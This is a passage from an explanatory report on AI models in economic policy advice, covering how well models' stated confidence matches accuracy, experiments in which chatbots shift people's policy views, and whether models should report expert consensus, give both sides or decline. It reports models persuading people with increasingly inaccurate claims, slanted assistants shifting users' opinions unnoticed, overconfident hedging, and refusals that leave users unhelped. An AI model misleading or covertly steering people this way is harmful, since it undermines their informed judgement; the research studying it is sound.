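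The scoring probably makes the economists look worse than they are. Their accuracy was highest at moderate confidence and fell at the highest levels, which Gürdal and Torul attribute to confident economists holding minority views. But confident economists are also more likely to choose "strongly agree", as in the vote on New York's land-use rules. Exact-match scoring counts that answer as wrong whenever "agree" is the most common answer, even though both are on the same side. The same tendency could also explain why all 15 models were less likely to match an economist who reported higher confidence, since the models almost never chose "strongly agree". The finding that 13 models were better calibrated than the economists is therefore weak evidence that the models' stated confidence is more reliable.

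### Predicting the results of policy trials

Tests whose answers become known only later avoid most of these problems. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), the closest of these to policy, tested whether six models could predict the results of economic studies before they were published. Nearly all the studies were randomised trials, and the others examined bans on phones in schools and limits on buying sugary drinks with food stamps.

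Economists often register a plan for a study before they have results. Vivalt had models write numerical questions from these plans, such as how many percentage points a treatment would add to the share of people who buy a product. The six models then answered without web access, giving an average forecast for each question and a range that should contain the reported result 80 per cent of the time. Vivalt used only results that first became public after a model's training data ended, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

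For five of the models, between 74.7 and 82.9 per cent of the results fell inside the range, close to the 80 per cent target. The exception was GPT-5.1, at 65.3 per cent. It was the only one of these models that Gürdal and Torul had also tested, and its calibration was among the worst in their tests too.

The models' ranges were informative, because their errors were generally larger where the ranges were wider. A forecaster could also reach 80 per cent by giving the same wide range for every study, but that would tell a policymaker very little. The models' average forecasts were informative as well. GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model, had a typical error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for a forecast based on the average result of the other papers.

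These results cover a selected minority of the 14,103 questions the models wrote, because most had no matching result in the published papers. Vivalt also chose studies with detailed plans, which may be easier to predict. With only 36 papers, the margins of error are wide enough to hide moderate miscalibration. These results are still the best evidence that recent models can express uncertainty about a policy's effects. They also suggest that someone considering a rent freeze would learn more by asking a model for a range for the freeze's effect on housing supply than by asking for a confidence score out of 10.

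*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4, an older model, to simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but they were systematically too large. A government could use them to pick the most promising of several messages and still expect far too much from it. The newest models in Vivalt's test exaggerated less. When a forecast was larger by 0.10 standard deviations, the reported effect was typically larger by 0.086 to 0.090.

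### Economic indicators and other events

Models also forecast economic statistics well, but most of the research measures only accuracy. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with web search on estimating 16 American indicators, such as inflation and payrolls, before their official release. Over six months, GPT-5 tied with the consensus of professional economists on a score weighted toward indicators that move share prices. The models gave single numbers rather than ranges, so the study does not show whether they could identify which of their estimates were likely to be wrong.

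The same limit applies to *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2024), where simulated forecasters predicted GDP and unemployment more accurately than the real ones in 63 to 81 per cent of the surveys. The models relied heavily on the humans' earlier forecasts, and leaving these out raised the errors by at least 53 per cent. Most of the surveys also date from before the models' training ended. Telling a model to ignore what happened later may not work, since *Fake Date Tests* (2026) found signs that several models did not fully follow such an instruction.

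*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested whether five models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. All five were overconfident, even though the prompt told them to be calibrated. GPT-5.2 was 80.1 per cent confident on average and right 65.3 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a smaller gap, with average confidence of 73.8 per cent and accuracy of 69.3 per cent. When GPT-5.2 was more than 90 per cent confident, it was wrong 28 per cent of the time.

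Nel also reports an expected calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but this figure is unreliable. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", while GPT-5.2 apparently gave its confidence in whichever answer it chose. Only one of its 300 numbers was below 50 per cent, although 60 per cent of the questions resolved to "no". If it did answer this way, the scoring treated a confident, correct "no" as a serious mistake. The averages above don't have this problem, but only four of the questions were about economics, and many were about sport or entertainment.

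Language models can be underconfident. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models predicted the 104 matches of the football tournament, and the outcome each model rated most likely happened more often than it had estimated. Expected calibration errors ranged from 0.068 for Gemini to 0.116 for Claude. A user therefore can't correct for overconfidence by subtracting a fixed amount from every probability a model gives.

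Forecasting systems have improved quickly. ForecastBench, a continuing test on real events, compares them with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. An earlier update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 and was still behind the superforecasters. By July 2026, several systems were statistically level with them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters last gave predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. The leading system also searches for recent information and combines several models, which an ordinary chatbot conversation usually does not.

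### Hedging in words

Chatbots answering questions about tariffs usually express confidence through phrases such as "probably" or "economists generally agree" rather than numbers. People can use these phrases to judge reliability only if the wording changes with the model's accuracy.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether each hedge had a stable meaning for the model using it. They asked 13 models questions from 11 datasets, sampled more answers to each question, and measured how often these contradicted the model's original sentence. They took few contradictions as a sign of internal confidence, and averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given hedge.

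Most phrases had similar averages, and each phrase's average shifted between tasks. For GPT-5, a phrase's average predicted the model's confidence with a typical error of 0.11 on the same task and 0.26 on other tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking of phrases from least to most confident looked fairly stable across tasks, partly because Liu and Cohan had included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the average correlation between the rankings on different tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Whether a model hedges at all may therefore be more informative than which hedge it uses.

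A model can be consistent without being accurate, because it can repeat the same mistake every time. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison. They had one model rate, from 0 to 1, how decisively another worded each step of its reasoning on questions of very different difficulty.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Decisiveness of wording |
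|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Mathematics competition | 87% | 0.75 |
| QwQ-32B | Very hard expert questions | 11% | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Mathematics competition | 63% | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Very hard expert questions | 6% | 0.68 |

The models' wording became more cautious on the harder questions, but by much less than their accuracy fell. These are small open models, and the ratings cover their reasoning rather than the final answers that users read. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models hedge too little because they are biased towards sounding helpful and decisive. A 2023 study it covers found that models' stated confidence averaged 94 per cent regardless of how good their explanations were.

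None of these experiments focused on policy advice. The closest evidence comes from the models' answers to the economists' polls, where an answer of "uncertain" from Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave users some information about expert disagreement, but one from Grok 4.1 did not.

Users tend to make the problem worse. They generally overestimate how accurate models' answers are, according to UC Irvine's (2025) report on *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). Steyvers thinks developers can train models to give explanations that help users judge uncertainty. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking a model's confidence wording against results for each kind of task before presenting it as a calibrated probability. For policy advice, developers could use trials like Vivalt's to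 check whether effects that a model calls "likely" occur more often than those it calls "possible".

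## How far models change people's policy opinions

Slants and mistakes in models' policy answers matter more if the answers change people's minds. In experiments, a conversation of a few minutes with a model often changes how people answer a survey question. It is much less certain how long the change lasts, or how often people have such conversations outside experiments.

### Six economic beliefs

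DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied questions on which much of the public disagrees with most economists. In December 2025 and January 2026, they asked 2,414 Americans to choose, on each of six topics, between a statement of the economists' view and a statement of a common belief that most economists reject. These beliefs included the ideas that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for a citizen. Ninety-three per cent of respondents held at least one of the six beliefs.

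Each of the 2,144 people in the final sample exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 about a belief they held. The researchers instructed the model to persuade them of the economists' consensus with whatever arguments and tone would work best, but not to invent evidence. Participants rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation. Among those who had read no warning about the model, average agreement fell by 1.20 points. About 34 per cent reversed their view, meaning they no longer agreed with the belief at all or chose the economists' statement instead.

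Sapienza and Zingales simply told people what experts thought of the carbon tax, which raised support by only 3 percentage points. The topics and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the contrast fits Dan Williams's view that conversation persuades better.

The 1.20-point drop probably overstates the conversation's effect. Every participant talked with the model, so there is no control group to show how far answers would have moved without the conversation. The researchers also selected people because they agreed with a belief, and someone who had agreed on a whim might have given a lower number the second time anyway. The researchers did not ask participants again weeks later, so the study can't show whether the change lasted.

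Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources favouring the party they opposed. A stronger warning added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. After the stronger warning, agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28 per cent less than it fell without a warning, and 22 per cent of participants reversed their view. The milder warning reduced the fall by 23 per cent. A neutral note that AI systems can be biased made almost no difference.

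The researchers assigned the warnings at random, so this comparison is more reliable than the raw shift, but it may understate the warning's effect. If agreement would have fallen by 0.3 points without any conversation, the model accounts for 0.90 points of the fall without a warning and 0.56 points with the stronger one. In that case, the stronger warning reduced the model's effect by 38 per cent.

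Participants who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, so they had not lost interest. The warnings had about the same effect on Democrats, Republicans, and people whose belief went against their own party's position. Accusations of political bias can therefore make a model less able to correct mistaken beliefs about economics, whether or not the accusations are fair.

### Deliberate persuasion

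If conversations can move opinion this much, a campaign or a government could deliberately use models to win people over. A developer could also release a model with an unintended slant, which it would repeat to millions of users. If most models give the same answer, people may encounter fewer competing views, even when no side benefits. Most experiments address deliberate persuasion, because researchers tell the model which position to argue for.

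The largest is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which the journal Science published. They had 76,977 British adults talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, which gives

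persuasive effect = average agreement after a persuasive conversation − average agreement in the control group

The average effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the statement. It varied considerably with the model and its instructions, so a fixed shift like the one in the Financial Times simulation describes it poorly. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points, and those told to provide facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

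Giving models information about the participant, so they could tailor their arguments, increased the change in opinion by less than half a point on average. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Tuning could matter more. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and an August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two were about the same size.

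When the researchers contacted participants again a month after their short conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the model's effect on their opinions remained.

A companion experiment in Nature, by Lin and colleagues, tested whether models could change people's views of candidates. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that before the 2024 American election, 2,306 Americans talked with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, knowing that it would try to persuade them. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris supporters moved almost 4 points toward Trump on a 100-point scale after talking with the pro-Trump model, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris after talking with the pro-Harris model. Few of them changed how they planned to vote. In similar experiments with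 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, people moved about 10 points toward the candidate they liked less.

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the experiment, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that about a third of the effect remained after a month. They compare the American result with political advertising, which shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose because someone can feel 3 points warmer toward a candidate and still vote for the opponent.

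Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared models with videos more directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025, they assigned 12,988 Americans to one of two issues. On immigration, some people watched a video of up to a minute arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge residents, and others talked with a model that argued the same. The video raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points and the models by 20.3. On the minimum wage, models arguing against a federal rise to $15 an hour won over 13.6 per cent of people, while a campaign video in an earlier study won over an estimated 5.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect on both issues.

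Economists disagree more about the minimum wage than about rent freezes, yet a few minutes with a model still shifted the views of more than one person in eight on the minimum wage. A model's ability to persuade apparently does not depend on expert consensus.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The conversations took place in text, so the result may not hold for spoken debate.

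### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues counted 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations and had a model with web search rate their accuracy. On a subset, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81 per cent of the claims were more accurate than not.

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But methods that increased the number of claims often made the claims less accurate. When instructed to rely on facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78 per cent were accurate.

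Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what a model would do if someone combined every method that increased persuasion.

| | Average of the conditions tested | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

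Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average condition and between six and seven in the most persuasive condition.

The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one of Meta's Llama models to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand of MIT, who worked on both the Science and Nature experiments, told Science News that a model asked for enough facts eventually runs out of good ones. A developer may therefore be able to avoid much of the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. In the same experiments, training Llama models on successful conversations made their claims more accurate without making the models less persuasive, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's model changed many people's minds when instructed not to invent evidence.

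Instructing a model to give more information does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le gave models the same instruction to argue with facts and evidence. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4's and Grok 4's.

Lin and colleagues found that models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what models "know". A gap in the models' knowledge of conservative arguments would produce this result, but so would a candidate whose positions were harder to defend accurately. Either way, a voter who asks a model to make the best case for each side may get a less reliable case for the right.

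### Slants that users don't notice

People who use a chatbot for information or help with writing usually don't expect it to take a side. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied this situation with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. They instructed GPT-3.5 to answer as a liberal or a conservative, and used a neutral version for comparison. Participants knew only that they would be using AI language models.

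In one task, participants learned about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than a standard marriage. About 81 per cent began by asking what the topic was, much as they would with a search engine. In the other task, they played a city mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then revised it.

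Participants moved toward the model's slant in both tasks, often against their own party's usual position. Democrats who talked with the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5 points. Republicans who talked with the liberal model gave education 5.0 points more and cut public safety by 6.6 points.

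The slanted models were probably more one-sided than an ordinary chatbot, since the researchers had told them which positions to favour. The result shows that people can absorb a slant while looking for information, but it is weaker evidence of how much they absorb from the milder lean of commercial models. The neutral version also moved members of both parties to the left on the two topics that liberals usually support, multifamily housing and the Lacey Act (a law against wildlife trafficking). Either a mild slant or ordinary information about an unfamiliar topic could have caused that shift.

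Slanted writing suggestions can also change opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026, describes two experiments in which a total of 2,582 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some had an AI assistant that offered to complete their sentences. The researchers had instructed the assistant to favour one side. A participant who typed "In my view" might see a suggested ending that called the death penalty unconstitutional.

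Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who had seen the assistant's suggestions were afterwards almost half a point closer to its position on a 1-to-5 scale. Even those who had accepted none of the suggestions moved. About three quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

In this study, a disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes did not protect people. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, participants who noticed the model's bias changed their opinions as much as those who did not. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings did reduce persuasion, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief general warning helped. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which covered 60 positions on British policy,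 people changed their minds less when they first saw a card disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade them.

The difference may arise because people who expect an argument can prepare objections, while a suggested ending to their own sentence hardly looks like an argument. If that is right, labels on chatbots will reduce the influence of open campaigning more than that of a slant in everyday writing tools.

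### Ordinary conversations and the variety of opinion

*DeliberationBench* came closer to ordinary use because it did not tell the models to persuade anyone. It had 4,088 Americans discuss one of 12 topics, including taxes and benefits, with one of six models, or talk about travel instead. Of those who discussed American political issues, 44 per cent said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

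That average counts movement in either direction, so it is not comparable with the 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. If one person moves up a point and another moves down one, the average movement is one point, but their average opinion has not changed. Some people also give slightly different answers when a survey repeats a question.

To judge whether the models' influence was desirable, the researchers compared it with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue before answering again. On average, the models moved people's opinions in similar directions to the polls. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about an unintended slant, but deliberative polls are only one standard of good influence, and a model could produce similar shifts by worse means.

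The six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, had statistically indistinguishable effects on people's views. This fits the earlier finding that models agree with one another far more often than economists do. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on the study of writing suggestions, told Science News that AI can homogenise "our words and creativity, but also our thoughts".

The experiments so far do not show opinions becoming more alike. In *DeliberationBench*, the spread of answers grew slightly after the conversations, by 0.11 points, but this was not clearly different from the growth in the group that talked about travel. In the deliberative polls, the spread had shrunk by 0.13. Conlon and Schwardmann did find that AI advice drew people's one-off choices closer together. Any loss of variety in opinions would probably come from years of use, which a single conversation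 cannot reproduce.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

About half of American adults use chatbots, but far fewer use them for politics. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in October 2026, 8 per cent were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The figure was 11 per cent among adults under 50 and 4 per cent among older adults (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026).

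Of the people who used chatbots this way, 76 per cent looked for candidates' positions and 71 per cent checked claims they had come across elsewhere. Forty per cent, or about 3 per cent of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for.

Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, according to his interview in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). ChatGPT offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose but said it should not tell him how to vote. Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University warned that a chatbot may select points that reinforce the way a person already leans, leaving them more confident without having learned much.

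Other surveys give somewhat higher figures for broader uses. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that about four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information and 13 per cent used them for news. In Pew's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 9 per cent said in August 2025 that they got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and 75 per cent said they never did.

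These figures may all miss some exposure to policy arguments. A tenant who asks ChatGPT why the rent has gone up may read a case for or against rent control without thinking of it as politics or news. People also see AI answers without opening a chatbot. In a poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15 per cent planned to seek political information from chatbots, but many more were likely to see AI summaries in search results (caucusai, 2026, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*).

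### An estimate for the whole population

The effect of models on public opinion about a policy depends on how many people discuss it with a model, how far they move, and how much of the movement lasts:

change in average opinion = reach × effect × persistence

Reach is the share of adults who discuss the policy with a model. Effect is their average shift in one direction, on a scale from 0 to 100, and persistence is the share of that shift that remains. No study has measured all three for the same policy and people, so every number in this example is an assumption, including those taken from a survey or an experiment.

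| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (assumed) | 2% | 13% | 40% |
| Effect (assumed) | 1 point | 3 points | 9.4 points |
| Persistence (assumed) | 15% | 36% | 42% |
| Change in average opinion | 0.003 points | 0.14 points | 1.6 points |

The low case assumes that a quarter of the 8 per cent who ask chatbots about elections also ask about the policy. The middle case assumes that everyone who gets news from chatbots discusses the policy with them, and the high case assumes the same of everyone who uses chatbots to search for information. The high case also assumes that an ordinary answer changes people's opinions as much as one written to persuade them, which is unlikely.

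The effect in the middle estimate is too small for ordinary opinion polls to detect. Even the effect in the high estimate would matter mainly for policies that divide the public almost evenly. A change of 1.6 points in average agreement doesn't mean that 1.6 per cent of people switch sides, since many would only become a little more or less sure.

The calculation assumes that all models move opinion in the same direction. If 70 per cent of conversations moved people 3 points to the left and 30 per cent moved them 3 points to the right, the average shift would be only 1.2 points to the left. A slant shared by all models therefore shifts average opinion more than slants of the same size in opposing directions. If conservatives and progressives chose different models, the average might hardly change while the two groups moved further apart.

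The estimate could be too low because people who talk with a chatbot every day may receive the same slant many times. The effects could add up, or they could level off after the first few conversations. The estimate would also rise if more people asked chatbots about politics, because it depends as much on how many people are reached as on how much each person is affected. The share of people who ask about politics could still grow a lot.

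### The sceptics' case

Many researchers expect the real effect to be near the bottom of this range. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) review decades of campaign research and argue that mass persuasion is hard whatever the technology. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. That result is evidence against the idea that small effects must add up with repetition.

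According to Simon and Altay, people interpret politics through loyalties they formed early in life, and they pay little attention to messages they didn't ask for. Corrections of false claims make people's beliefs more accurate but barely change how they feel about a candidate. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* adds that most people will still see relatively little political news even if everyone uses AI. Hackenburg and colleagues share part of this doubt, since they don't know whether people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations outside a survey.

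Chen, Kalla and Le's results also support the sceptics. The campaign video in their experiment changed the answers of more than 13 per cent of viewers, although advertising has almost no measurable effect on votes in real campaigns. An opinion on college fees is easier to change than a vote, but much of the difference probably arises because people in a survey pay attention, hear only one side and answer immediately. Models' effects would shrink outside a survey for the same reasons.

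Part of this case has good replies. People usually see advertisements without wanting to, whereas they choose to ask a chatbot a question and want the answer. Presidential votes are also unusually hard to influence, because most voters already know the candidates and have a party. The effects were larger where opinions were less settled. Vargiu and Nai report that Lin and colleagues' models moved Americans by 2 to 4 points on Harris and Trump, but by more than 10 on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

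Most policy questions resemble the ballot measure more than the presidential race. Few people have a firm view on land-use rules or the design of a carbon tax, and party loyalty guides them less. The sceptics are probably right that models will rarely decide national elections, but their evidence is weaker for policy questions on which people have no opinion yet and might ask a chatbot for that reason.

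### Officials who write policy

An estimate of average opinion gives everyone equal weight, but a model that influences a minister or a mayor can affect people who never use a chatbot. Some officials consult models. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, had unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, told his colleagues afterwards.

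In March 2025, New Scientist published ChatGPT records from Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, which it had obtained under freedom of information law. Kyle had asked ChatGPT why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. That August, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion.

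These cases don't show how common the practice is or whether a model changed anyone's position. The closest experimental evidence is the budget task, in which ordinary people played the role of mayor and moved money toward the priorities of a slanted model. A real mayor has finance staff and a council who may object, and probably knows the budget far better than the participants did. But if a mayor cut education by 5.7 points after consulting a model, it would affect every school in the city.

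Voters' willingness to support politicians who use AI to gather information on policy also depends on whether they trust the model. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, it was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower among people who had read the stronger warning about bias.

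## Whether a model should state the consensus, give both sides or decline

Developers have to decide how a model responds when someone asks for a policy recommendation. The model could report what experts conclude, present the main political positions evenly, or decline to recommend anything. Answers often combine these approaches, but the drawbacks of each are easier to see separately.

### Three answers about a rent freeze

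If someone asks whether their city should freeze rents for four years, a model that reports the consensus could answer, "Most economists doubt that a freeze would make affordable housing much more available. In a Clark Center poll about New York, 32 of the 41 leading economists who answered rejected that claim, and 3 accepted it. Several added that current tenants would gain."

The user learns how strongly professional opinion leans one way on one important effect. But the answer does not settle whether to have the freeze, because that also depends on how much weight sitting tenants should get.

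A model that gives both sides could answer, "Supporters want to protect tenants from sudden increases and keep neighbourhoods together. Opponents say that a freeze discourages building and repairs, and helps well-paid tenants as much as poor ones." The user learns what each side cares about, but not that most economists agree with the opponents about supply. If supporters also claim that the freeze will make affordable housing more available, presenting both sides equally gives the 3 economists the same standing as the 32.

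A model that declines could answer, "That is a political choice for you and your city, so I won't recommend either option." The user keeps the decision and avoids any slant the model has, but gets no help and may turn to a social media feed or a candidate's website instead. The user loses much less if the model declines only to recommend and still answers questions about what a freeze would do.

### The case for each rule

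Reporting the consensus makes most sense when specialists know something that most people don't. In such cases, giving both sides equal space misleads readers, who will reasonably assume that the evidence is about even.

Experts' answers can contain values as well as findings, which is a problem for a model that defers to them. If a model presented economists' votes in favour of a $9 minimum wage as a finding, it would be passing on a judgement about how to weigh higher pay against lost jobs, made by a profession that leans Democratic. On guns, the model's answer would also depend on whether it deferred to economists or to public health researchers.

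Giving both sides lets users weigh the arguments themselves. It also helps keep their trust. Harrison reports that more users trusted neutral answers, and people who suspect a model of bias are harder to persuade even when the model is right. But someone has to choose which sides to include. An answer that presents only the views of supporters and opponents of a rent freeze leaves out people who would prefer housing vouchers.

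The best argument for declining is that a popular model with a slant may give similar advice to millions of people, whereas a newspaper columnist with a slant is one voice among many. OpenAI gives a related reason for restraint in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), where it says it does not want its models to act on a view of what is good for society. But declining also has political effects, because it gives more influence to whatever source the user consults next, or favours the existing policy if the user gives up.

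These rules conflict less if a model applies them to different parts of a question. The essay *On OpenAI's Model Spec* expresses a suspicion that OpenAI is engaging in "bothsidesism". One reader suggested in a comment that developers should instead make models keenly aware of the difference between facts and values. On the rent freeze, such a model could answer, "A freeze directly protects people who already rent, but most economists doubt that it would do much for people still looking for a home. Nearly all of those polled expected looser land-use rules to bring substantially more housing investment. Which policy you prefer may depend on which group matters more to you."

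That answer is more useful than any of the other three, and the model can give it without deciding whose welfare counts for more. But the model must identify which claims are factual and how strong the evidence for each is. If it stated contested effects too confidently, it would still mislead the user.

### A question that values decide

Suppose a user asks how late in pregnancy the law should allow abortion. Doctors know roughly when a fetus can survive outside the womb, and social scientists can estimate how many women would travel elsewhere if their state banned abortion. Neither fact determines how to weigh the life of a fetus against a woman's control over her body, so the model has no expert consensus to report. If it quoted a medical association's position, it would be presenting doctors' moral views as medical knowledge.

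Giving the main positions works much better here, because it leaves out only a verdict that the model could not have justified. A model could answer, "Some people believe that a fetus has a right to life from conception and want the law to forbid nearly all abortions. Others believe that a woman's right to decide what happens to her body comes first throughout pregnancy. Many hold views in between and favour limits that tighten as the pregnancy advances."

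A user loses little when a model declines to recommend a policy, as long as the model still explains the arguments. Refusing to discuss abortion at all is worse, because the user may need to know what the law currently allows.

Even on abortion, a model should answer some questions with the research findings instead of giving both sides. If a user asks whether having an abortion causes breast cancer, the model should say that large studies have found no such effect.

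### Degrees of neutrality

Jillian Fisher, who led the experiment in which slanted chatbots changed people's city budgets, also co-wrote *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), which argues that no model can be fully neutral. One reason it gives is that inaction also has political effects. Some writers argue, for example, that staying neutral about racism helps it to continue. Neutrality is also technically difficult because training text and human raters may favour one side, the quality of the available text may differ between political viewpoints, and people prefer models that reinforce what they already think.

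Philosophers have made similar arguments about governments. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. A school might aim to favour no view of life and still influence which views its pupils adopt. Rawls thought it futile to try to prevent such effects, but Joseph Raz argued that neutrality can still be a matter of degree.

Fisher and colleagues use Raz's idea to propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four apply to single answers and include refusing, presenting several reasonable positions and being open about a bias. Three apply to a whole system, and the last relies on people having a variety of models to choose from. They tried the techniques on nine models with 7,314 political queries. According to *Embracing Contradiction*, refusals scored 100 per cent on safety but poorly on usefulness, while presenting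 several positions was fair but risked giving users too much information.

The perfect safety score is not very impressive, since an empty answer cannot contain anything harmful. Deciding which positions are "reasonable" is harder. Several positions on abortion law clearly are, but a developer also has to decide whether to count the view, held by 3 of 41 economists, that a rent freeze would make affordable housing much more available.

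### What the companies ask of their models

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, covers politics in a part called "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* sums up that part as having no agenda and being objective by default. The February 2025 version also told models to explain how much support each view has and give better-supported views more attention. This comes closer to reporting the consensus than to giving both sides equal space. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* raises the concern that popular opinion would then determine what counts as true.

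According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the document on 18 August 2026 and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters when someone asks how many extra homes a rent freeze will create, because the question assumes that a freeze will create some. Users can change ChatGPT's tone, but OpenAI promises in *Intellectual freedom by design* that these settings "don't change the facts".

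Anthropic's approach depends more explicitly on whether a consensus exists. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company says it wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, remain accurate, and try to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". One trait Anthropic has used in training is to give information and perspectives on abortion, gun control and immigration without taking sides. A model with this trait would discuss these subjects but decline to recommend a policy. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character it wants Claude to have, Anthropic asks for honesty as well as helpfulness and warns against false balance.

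Elon Musk described a different aim in April 2023, before xAI released Grok, when he promised a "maximum truth-seeking AI". This is closest to reporting what the evidence supports, but it doesn't specify whose account of the evidence the model should trust. In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which fits the same aim. Grok then gave offensive answers, which suggests that telling a model to be bold does not make it accurate.

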